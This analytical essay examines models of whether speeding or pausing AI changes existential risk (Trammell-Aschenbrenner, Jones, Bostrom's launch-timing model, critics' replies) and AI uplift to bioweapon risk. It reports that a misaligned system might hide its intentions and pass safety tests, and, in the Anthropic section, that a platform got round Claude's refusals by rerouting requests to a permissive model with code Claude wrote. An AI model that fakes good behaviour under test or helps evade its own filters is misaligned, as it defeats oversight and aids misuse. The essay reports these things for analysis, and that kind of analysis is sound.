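With $k=0.5$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. Raising $k$ to 1.5 makes survival impossible, because the danger grows too fast for the safety measures to contain. The formula also covers a halt, which the authors don't discuss at this point. With $k=0$, the dangerous technology stands still while safety keeps improving, and the chance of survival rises to 37 per cent, which makes a halt the safest policy in this example.

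AI could resemble the counterexample. Training a stronger AI system takes months, whereas parliaments and treaty negotiators usually need years, and better AI may not make them faster. If AI also speeds up safety research and government, the original model is a better guide.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism about policy has a similar weakness. They assume that somebody chooses the best balance between consumption and safety for society as a whole. A company in a race doesn't face that choice, since it keeps the profits of moving first and shares the danger with everybody else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future, but reply that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting before slowing down became safer.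 A failure of AI policy could well meet both conditions.

### Danger from the experiments themselves

To model step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard rate, raised to a power $\zeta$. Without any safety policy, cumulative risk becomes

$$X=\int \bar\delta A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\,\zeta-1}\,dA.$$

If $\zeta=1$, the speed disappears from the formula. If ten experiments each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 per cent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after the fifth raises the chance of survival to 95 per cent, but postponing the other five leaves it at about 90 per cent.

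If $\zeta$ is above 1, running experiments closer together makes them more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. At $\zeta=2$, doubling the speed doubles cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving the ten experiments falls from 90 to about 82 per cent. If $\zeta$ is below 1, running them closer together makes them safer.

Good policy makes speed look better here too. Once people are giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk whenever $\zeta<1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$. With the simulation's inputs, that limit is 5, so speed would help even if crowding were very dangerous. But in the simulation nobody gives up consumption for safety until about 2050, and before then the limit is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula overstates this benefit, because it assumes that one safety measure can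 protect against many experiments at once. That is true of testing sewage for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, since every laboratory needs its own.

Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. In that case, according to a passage from the December 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. To see why, let $v$ be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and let the yearly hazard be $s+cv^2$, where $s$ is state risk and $cv^2$ is the risk from crowded experiments. The risk per unit of progress is $s/v+cv$, which is lowest when $v=\sqrt{s/c}$. If state risk is 0.4 per cent a year and experiments at today's speed add 0.1 per cent, the safest speed is twice today's. If the two numbers are swapped, the safest speed is half today's.

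A best speed of progress above zero rules out stopping for ever, but it could still be well below the present speed. So 2PM, a business newsletter, is wrong to conclude from the paper that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely once any danger exists.

### Applying the model to AI

*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the argument to AI. It says that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the time spent exposed to the risks. This is right if the danger comes from living with unfinished AI systems. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, taking them in five years is no safer than taking them in twenty, and it is more dangerous if people need the extra time to learn.

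A halt to frontier AI would also leave other technologies free to advance. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* compares it to the regulation of nuclear power, which probably slowed American growth over the following 45 years but didn't stop it, because other industries carried on. In the Trammell-Aschenbrenner model, refusing to use a dangerous technology is one way a rich society gives up some wealth to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that opponents of heavy AI regulation need other reasons.

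AI is unusual, though, because it may speed up everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gives a rough idea of the benefit. In it, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from 65 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points. If the simulated hazard represents everything except AI, and AI brings about the leap, then an added risk from AI of 1.1 per cent would cancel the gain. An AI that immediately ended all other danger would improve the chance of survival as long as its own risk was below 35 per cent. To offset Ord's 10 per cent risk from AI, the leap would have to be roughly seventy years. Some people in the field expect progress on that scale, but the case for speed then depends much more on that forecast than on the theorem.

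Recent papers, including Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), apply the distinction between state risk and step risk directly to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that whether slowing down lowers total risk depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress, split equally between state and step risk. The underlying judgement comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If developers paused for that year at the start, the chance of catastrophe afterwards would fall from 75 to about 39 per cent, though the pause would add some state risk. Doubling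 the speed of progress could lower the chance of catastrophe to 65 per cent at best, because it would halve the state risk but not change the step risk. It would also leave less time for safety research.

A year's pause looks very good on these figures, and a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year hardly affects the comparison. But nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the reduction is close to zero, the pause only adds risk.

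### Does the dangerous period end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a temporary time of perils, according to Harris (2023) in *Summary*. Thorstad mainly disputes the belief that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than other good causes. He argues that this belief is true only if the dangerous period is fairly short, at fewer than 50 centuries, and the risk then falls below 1 per cent a century. Otherwise, averting one catastrophe achieves much less, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

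Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument that the period of danger is temporary, but he has three objections to it. In the early model, risk came from consumption, but the worst dangers seem to come from technology. The model also assumed that enough safety work would control the risks, but some safety work is dangerous, such as learning to deflect asteroids. Finally, real societies may not behave optimally.

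In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his point about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But by requiring $\beta$ to exceed $\alpha$, they simply assume that spending on safety can always outpace the danger, which Thorstad questions. They acknowledge that the problem of bad policy also remains.

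One reader of Harris complained that Thorstad had discussed AI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason many people expect the danger to end. Another argued that a very advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would have no new technologies left to surprise it. A third thought that AI systems might escape human control in any century, for as long as they are much cleverer than people. A fourth cited a calculation in Thorstad's paper that if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent every century, an AI that permanently halved it would raise the expected value of humanity's future from four centuries' worth to nine. That is a large gain, but far less than the millions of years that enthusiasts have in mind.

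Thorstad's doubts weaken the case for speed more than the case for a halt. If the hazard rate never falls close to zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and the only question is when. A world halted at a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year lasts 10,000 years on average, compared with about 1,000 for one that speeds up and ends with a permanent hazard of 0.1 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when $\gamma$ is below 1.

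### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster AI raises the total risk, people might accept that in exchange for becoming richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, his model treats AI as a pure step risk, meaning that each proportional gain in technology carries the same danger at any speed. In the model, there is a level of technology at which it is best to stop.

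In a simple version of the trade-off, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and can be stopped safely at any time. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. The best stopping date maximises the chance of survival multiplied by how good life is afterwards. If $\gamma=1$, that date comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If $\gamma=2$, it comes after about four and a half years, at a risk of 4 per cent. At $\gamma=2$, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of no more than one in seven, because life can only get about a sixth better than it is now.

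So the assumption that extra consumption soon loses its appeal makes growth lead to safety in one model and makes people unwilling to gamble on growth in the other. But according to the account of Jones's paper in Faster, please!, people could reasonably accept more risk if AI helped them live longer, because that benefit directly offsets the danger of dying. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is optimal under certain assumptions.

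Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

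*The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, compares futures that range from abundance to extinction. It similarly concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that present efforts are too small.

The most optimistic results of the Trammell-Aschenbrenner model assume that people spend the right amount on reducing risk, so it matters how far real spending falls short. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this is much too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also reduces smaller disasters. But Jones considers it worthwhile to spend one per cent of American GDP, about $300 billion, on AI risk alone. Ord's figure would have to be too low by a factor of about 3,000 for real spending to match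 that.

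## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to build superintelligence

The growth models measure what people could gain from AI mainly in consumption. Bostrom measures it in years of life, which makes the possible gain far larger. He objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because somebody who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. He prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient who has severe heart disease and expects to live only a few more months. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient has to consider how quickly the disease is getting worse and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

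### The 97 per cent figure

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Suppose that superintelligence cures ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everybody with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

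$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97 per cent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom said he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He also said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The comparison with never launching also leaves out launching later, when the technology is safer, which most cautious people prefer.

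### When to stop waiting

Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. Let $p$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose the risk falls from there at a continuous rate $k$ as the launch is delayed.

A successful launch gives each person $1/m_1$ more years on average, so launching now is worth $(1-p)/m_1$ years. Now suppose that people wait for a very short time $dt$. They gain $dt$ years of ordinary life. The risk also falls by $kp\,dt$, which is worth $kp\,dt/m_1$ years. Against that, each person has a chance $m_0\,dt$ of dying before the launch and losing everything it offered. Gains and losses balance when

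$$1+\frac{kp}{m_1}=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}.$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and solving for $p$ gives the risk at which to launch:

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0}.$$

Above $p^*$ it is better to wait, and below it better to launch. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper reaches the same answer by another route. It gives the best launch date directly, for a starting risk $p_0$, as

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

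After $t^*$ years the risk is $p_0e^{-kt^*}$, which works out to exactly $p^*$.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, so that $k$ is about 0.105. With a life expectancy of 40 years before launch and 1,400 after it, $m_0$ is 0.025 and $m_1$ is about 0.0007. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 per cent, after 9.4 years.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress shorten the wait. If the starting risk is again 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, they should wait only 1.7 years, because by then the safety work is nearly done. A reader who rebuilt the model found an error in the paper's table of waiting times. For a 95 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

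The same reader worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would put off the launch for ever. They wouldn't, because the risk keeps falling and would eventually drop below the fixed threshold. Bostrom does see a danger of delay for a different reason, which is that people may procrastinate, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into cold water in a minute.

More seriously, the model overstates how many people die during a short wait. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 200 million people would die in the first year. In reality 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The constant rate moves many deaths forward, because most people are young and will die decades from now. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the launch comes after about 20 years, at a risk of 6 per cent. That wait is too long, because today's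 population will die faster as it ages, so the best answer for these inputs is between 9 and 20 years.

### The same rule for humanity's survival

The rule can also serve someone who takes the impersonal view and mainly wants humanity to survive. In place of ordinary mortality, $m_0$ becomes the background existential hazard, and $m_1$ becomes zero if a successful launch ends that hazard. The example that follows is an illustration and not one of Bostrom's results, since he leaves the impersonal view for later work. It uses a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in the Trammell-Aschenbrenner model, and the same AI risk as before. Then

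$$p^*=\frac{0.001}{0.105+0.001}\approx 0.9\%.$$

The risk takes nearly 38 years to fall that far.

| Launch date | AI risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years (best for people alive today) | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 37.7 years (best for humanity's survival) | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

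The technology and the pace of safety research are the same in every row, so the ethical premise alone moves the best date by 28 years. If the starting risk is Ord's 10 per cent, the person-affecting rule would mean launching immediately and the impersonal rule waiting 22 years.

The impersonal answer depends heavily on the background hazard. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait would be 17 years with a background hazard of 1 per cent a year and about 60 years with one of 0.01 per cent. A long wait makes sense only if safety research keeps making progress and nobody else launches in the meantime. Bostrom credits an earlier model by Binder (2021) with the same basic trade-off between background risk and launch risk.

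In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had himself shown that very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they make existential catastrophe less likely. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would remove 1 per cent of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of having a future at all by one percentage point. Realistic delays are much shorter, because background dangers accumulate in the meantime.

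People with even a modest concern for future generations would have much less reason to hurry. The reader who found the mistake in the table also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent.

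### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about years in the distant future than about the next few. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

Bostrom adds discounting and other refinements to the timing model one by one. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the results are:

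| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 8.4 years |

Discounting on its own lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of life after launch much more than it reduces the weight given to dying soon. It can shorten the wait if life after launch would be much better than life now, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. But in this example no improvement would be large enough to justify launching at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34 per cent, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that future.

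The last row allows for people who value extra years less when they already expect many. If $x$ is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life, its value is

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma=0.26$, a typical figure in health economics. This is quite a small amount of caution. Someone with that value of $\gamma$ would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a 60 per cent chance of doubling $x$. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and probably not many more would do so at 60 to 40. His model may therefore be bolder than most of the people it describes.

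### Build quickly, release slowly

So far, safety research has made progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go much faster once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help with their work, and to slow down later as the easy problems run out. In one of his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, 25 per cent a year for the following year, 5 per cent a year for five more years and 2 per cent a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, but by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years.

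This is his main reason for recommending a short pause between building the technology and releasing it. In that scenario, the best pause lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

It can also be better to reach the pause sooner. Suppose the technology is five years away, the starting risk is 50 per cent, and safety work before the technology arrives reduces the risk by only 5 per cent a year. The best plan would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

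The pause ends while the danger is still very high. The launch takes place at a risk of 26 per cent if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and at 32 per cent if it is 80 per cent. With the same schedule and an initial risk of 50 per cent, someone who takes the impersonal view and assumes a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would wait nearly eighty years. So the advice to keep the pause short depends on the person-affecting view as well as on the pattern of safety research.

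The advice to hurry beforehand also assumes that building the system faster does no harm except to leave less time for safety work, but a rushed project might choose a design that is harder to make safe. Someone must also be willing to hold back the finished system. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety work but not the year after it, unless competitors stopped too.

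The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If nearly finished AI doubled the death rate by helping people make weapons or start wars, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 per cent would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that developers know how dangerous their system is. At the start, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails the test 30 per cent of the time. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the average to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent.

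Developers who can test a system for safety should choose a launch policy instead of a fixed date, launching early after a run of passes and holding back after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. The gains are small, partly because the tests are crude. They would be smaller still if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Häggström thinks a misaligned superintelligence could probably hide its intentions, and says present systems are beginning to show the awareness of their situation that this would require.

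### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the simple timing model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain from a much better life, so their best date is earlier.

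Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues this view favours an earlier launch, because those with the most to gain from speed tend to be the worst off. Poor countries have younger populations, but this doesn't fully make up for their shorter life expectancy.

Bostrom considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then have the stronger claim, and they would want to wait. He rejects this because old age is unattractive mainly due to illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that they valued even the lives they had. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange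 for excellent health.

All this assumes that the badly off would get the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then hardly change, and almost any risk of catastrophe would be too high. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who gets the benefits. The argument from fairness is incomplete without answers to them, because a poor person who shares the risk but not the cure is worse off.

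### Consent and the future of humanity

Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is most disturbed that the paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

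Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide, just as a patient can hear the odds before choosing. His comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient can avoid the risks of surgery by refusing it, but a person who refuses superintelligence faces the same risk as everyone else once somebody launches it.

Häggström also suspects that the narrow ethical framework lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as mere calculations. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which competing ethical theories have influence according to how plausible they are. His earlier work had concentrated on the impersonal view, and he saw value in working out what the person-affecting view implies.

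The reader who found the mistake in the table based another objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then gives two offers the same value. The first is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and a 3 per cent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people certainly die so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second offer monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. The reader added that the problem remains at lower risks, since the timing model can favour launching at a risk of 32 per cent.

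Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores fairness and much else. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same. His reply explains why the second offer is repellent, but not why somebody who wants humanity to continue should accept the first.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years captures neither wish. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, argued that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive had a happy life. He added that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend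 far more on today's citizens than on the distant future, and often leave large debts to later generations. This suggests that people care much less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care at all. The calculation with the 10 per cent sacrifice requires only moderate concern for future generations.

### Deaths during a delay

If superintelligence could have saved everyone who dies during the wait, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths. So even someone who counts only existing people, and cares only about how many die, should accept a year's delay if it lowers that risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

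Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who joined the discussion of Bostrom's paper, thinks people who want a pause give these deaths too little weight. One critic told him that delayed medicine is a lost benefit and not a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Barnett replied that someone who stops an operation at gunpoint harms the patient, and that a government would likewise harm patients by forbidding AI research. The critic answered that patients have a claim on their surgeon but the public has no right to discoveries nobody has made. If the distinction between harms and lost benefits matters, it favours caution, because releasing a system that kills people is a harm by either side's definition.

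Barnett also objects to giving future people overriding weight. If the future could hold more than $10^{23}$ people, even a tiny change in their prospects would outweigh the interests of everyone alive today. He rejects any moral theory with that result, and says he would do so even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

His other argument is that extinction by AI differs from extinction by an asteroid, because the AI systems that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation. A utilitarian who treats all conscious beings equally would then consider the loss much smaller than the usual argument for delay assumes. Critics answer that the AI systems might not be conscious, and might fill the universe with things of no value. Barnett replies that they might equally matter more than humans do, and that nobody has good evidence either way. Such uncertainty about the value of an AI civilisation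 is hardly a reason to risk human civilisation.

He accepts that people who think AI will probably kill everyone have good reason to delay it. He thinks faster progress is the better personal choice for those who put the risk below about 15 per cent. But he argues against letting future people outweigh everyone else, and a person can agree with him and still think future people deserve some weight.

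### Other ways to live longer

Several readers doubted that the choice is between superintelligence and an ordinary lifespan. Biologists might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of specialised AI. Some also suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

Bostrom's models allow for a medical breakthrough of this kind. In the scenario with a burst of safety progress and an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, it would be 14.9 years. If people became confident that such a breakthrough was coming within five years, they could postpone superintelligence for decades, since most of them would live to see the breakthrough.

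One critic complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because the main tables leave this possibility out. Bostrom gave no number in reply, but said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He agreed that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

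Readers also questioned whether death is the worst possible outcome. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the models imply. Bostrom, by contrast, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which would raise the acceptable chance of misalignment. Neither he nor his readers quantified either possibility.

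Bostrom also argues that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order would be terrible for people alive today, even if humanity later recovered. He thinks the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI if people could become safe from these dangers and from disease and ageing.

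## Engineered pandemics: AI for attackers and for defenders

Bostrom sees engineered pandemics as one of the dangers that count against waiting for superintelligence. They are also the best test of whether AI protects people from other catastrophes. In Ord's table they are the largest named risk apart from AI, at 1 in 30 over a century, and AI could greatly raise or lower that risk. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help people make a vaccine or make a pathogen more dangerous. AI's effect on the risk therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

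By the break-even rule, an AI that removed all of Ord's estimated pandemic risk and had no other benefit would justify an added risk of up to about 3.5 per cent over the century, roughly a third of his estimate of the risk from AI. If AI also makes pandemics more likely before it makes them less likely, it would justify less added risk.

### What novices can do with AI

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps people with little training in biology, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had AI models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The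 models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human help on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Four people with AI completed the central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

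So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and there were signs of one. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with AI. On one basic laboratory skill, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

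These people needed more than good written advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, and the models often recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

More knowledgeable models may not fix this. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The laboratory trial began after that, and the novices still struggled.

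But models have improved a good deal since then. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a newer OpenAI model with its biological content filters off and found that it beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four tests of biological knowledge (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It was also good at longer tasks, such as designing proteins on a computer. Nobody has repeated the 153-person trial with models this capable.

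The trial also leaves open how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked. They are far fewer than novices, but a little help could take them much further.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

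In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed work, which could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model instead. Claude had written much of the code for this rerouting, because the operator described the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

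Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a pathogen that might become able to cause a pandemic. Because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger models, this researcher ended up using its weakest ones, which helped mainly with data analysis and study design. In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model to draft a complete grant application about a family of viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same findings could help someone strengthen one.

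The last two cases involved toxins with possible medical uses. Toxins can be weapons, but they don't spread from person to person, so these cases have little bearing on pandemics.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the cases before Anthropic published them, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic itself doesn't think the cases show that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat, but it does think they show that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get round its controls. It searched 30 days of activity connected with such states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

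Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The company says it can't offer the same assurance about today's models, so it has restricted them more tightly. These restrictions also hinder biologists working on vaccines, so Anthropic proposes giving the most powerful biological capabilities only to scientists whose identity and employer it has checked.

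### How much the yearly risk might rise

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If that increase lasted a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would rise from 3 to 14 per cent.

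Most of the forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030, but it had already done so, according to a TIME article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. AI had therefore met at least one condition for the higher estimate.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, reaches similar numbers with a simple model. In the model, AI enables another 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a dangerous pathogen, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The paper estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic.

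Both estimates assume that AI makes many more people capable of an attack, but the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this. If the experts' 0.3 per cent rose only in line with the novices' success on a typical task, it would become about 0.4 per cent, or 0.8 per cent at the top of the plausible range. This comparison is crude because a real attacker might have more training, more time and a better model.

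These are also estimates of the chance of a large epidemic, and one that kills 100,000 people is far from a civilisational catastrophe. Covid killed millions without causing such a catastrophe. Nobody has good evidence about how often a deliberate epidemic would turn into something much worse, so the forecasts can't simply replace Ord's 1 in 30.

GovAI finds that safeguards could lower the risk significantly. But safeguards would have to prevent four out of five of the expected epidemics to bring the experts' figure back down from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent. Filters on commercial models probably can't do that alone, because people can use other models.

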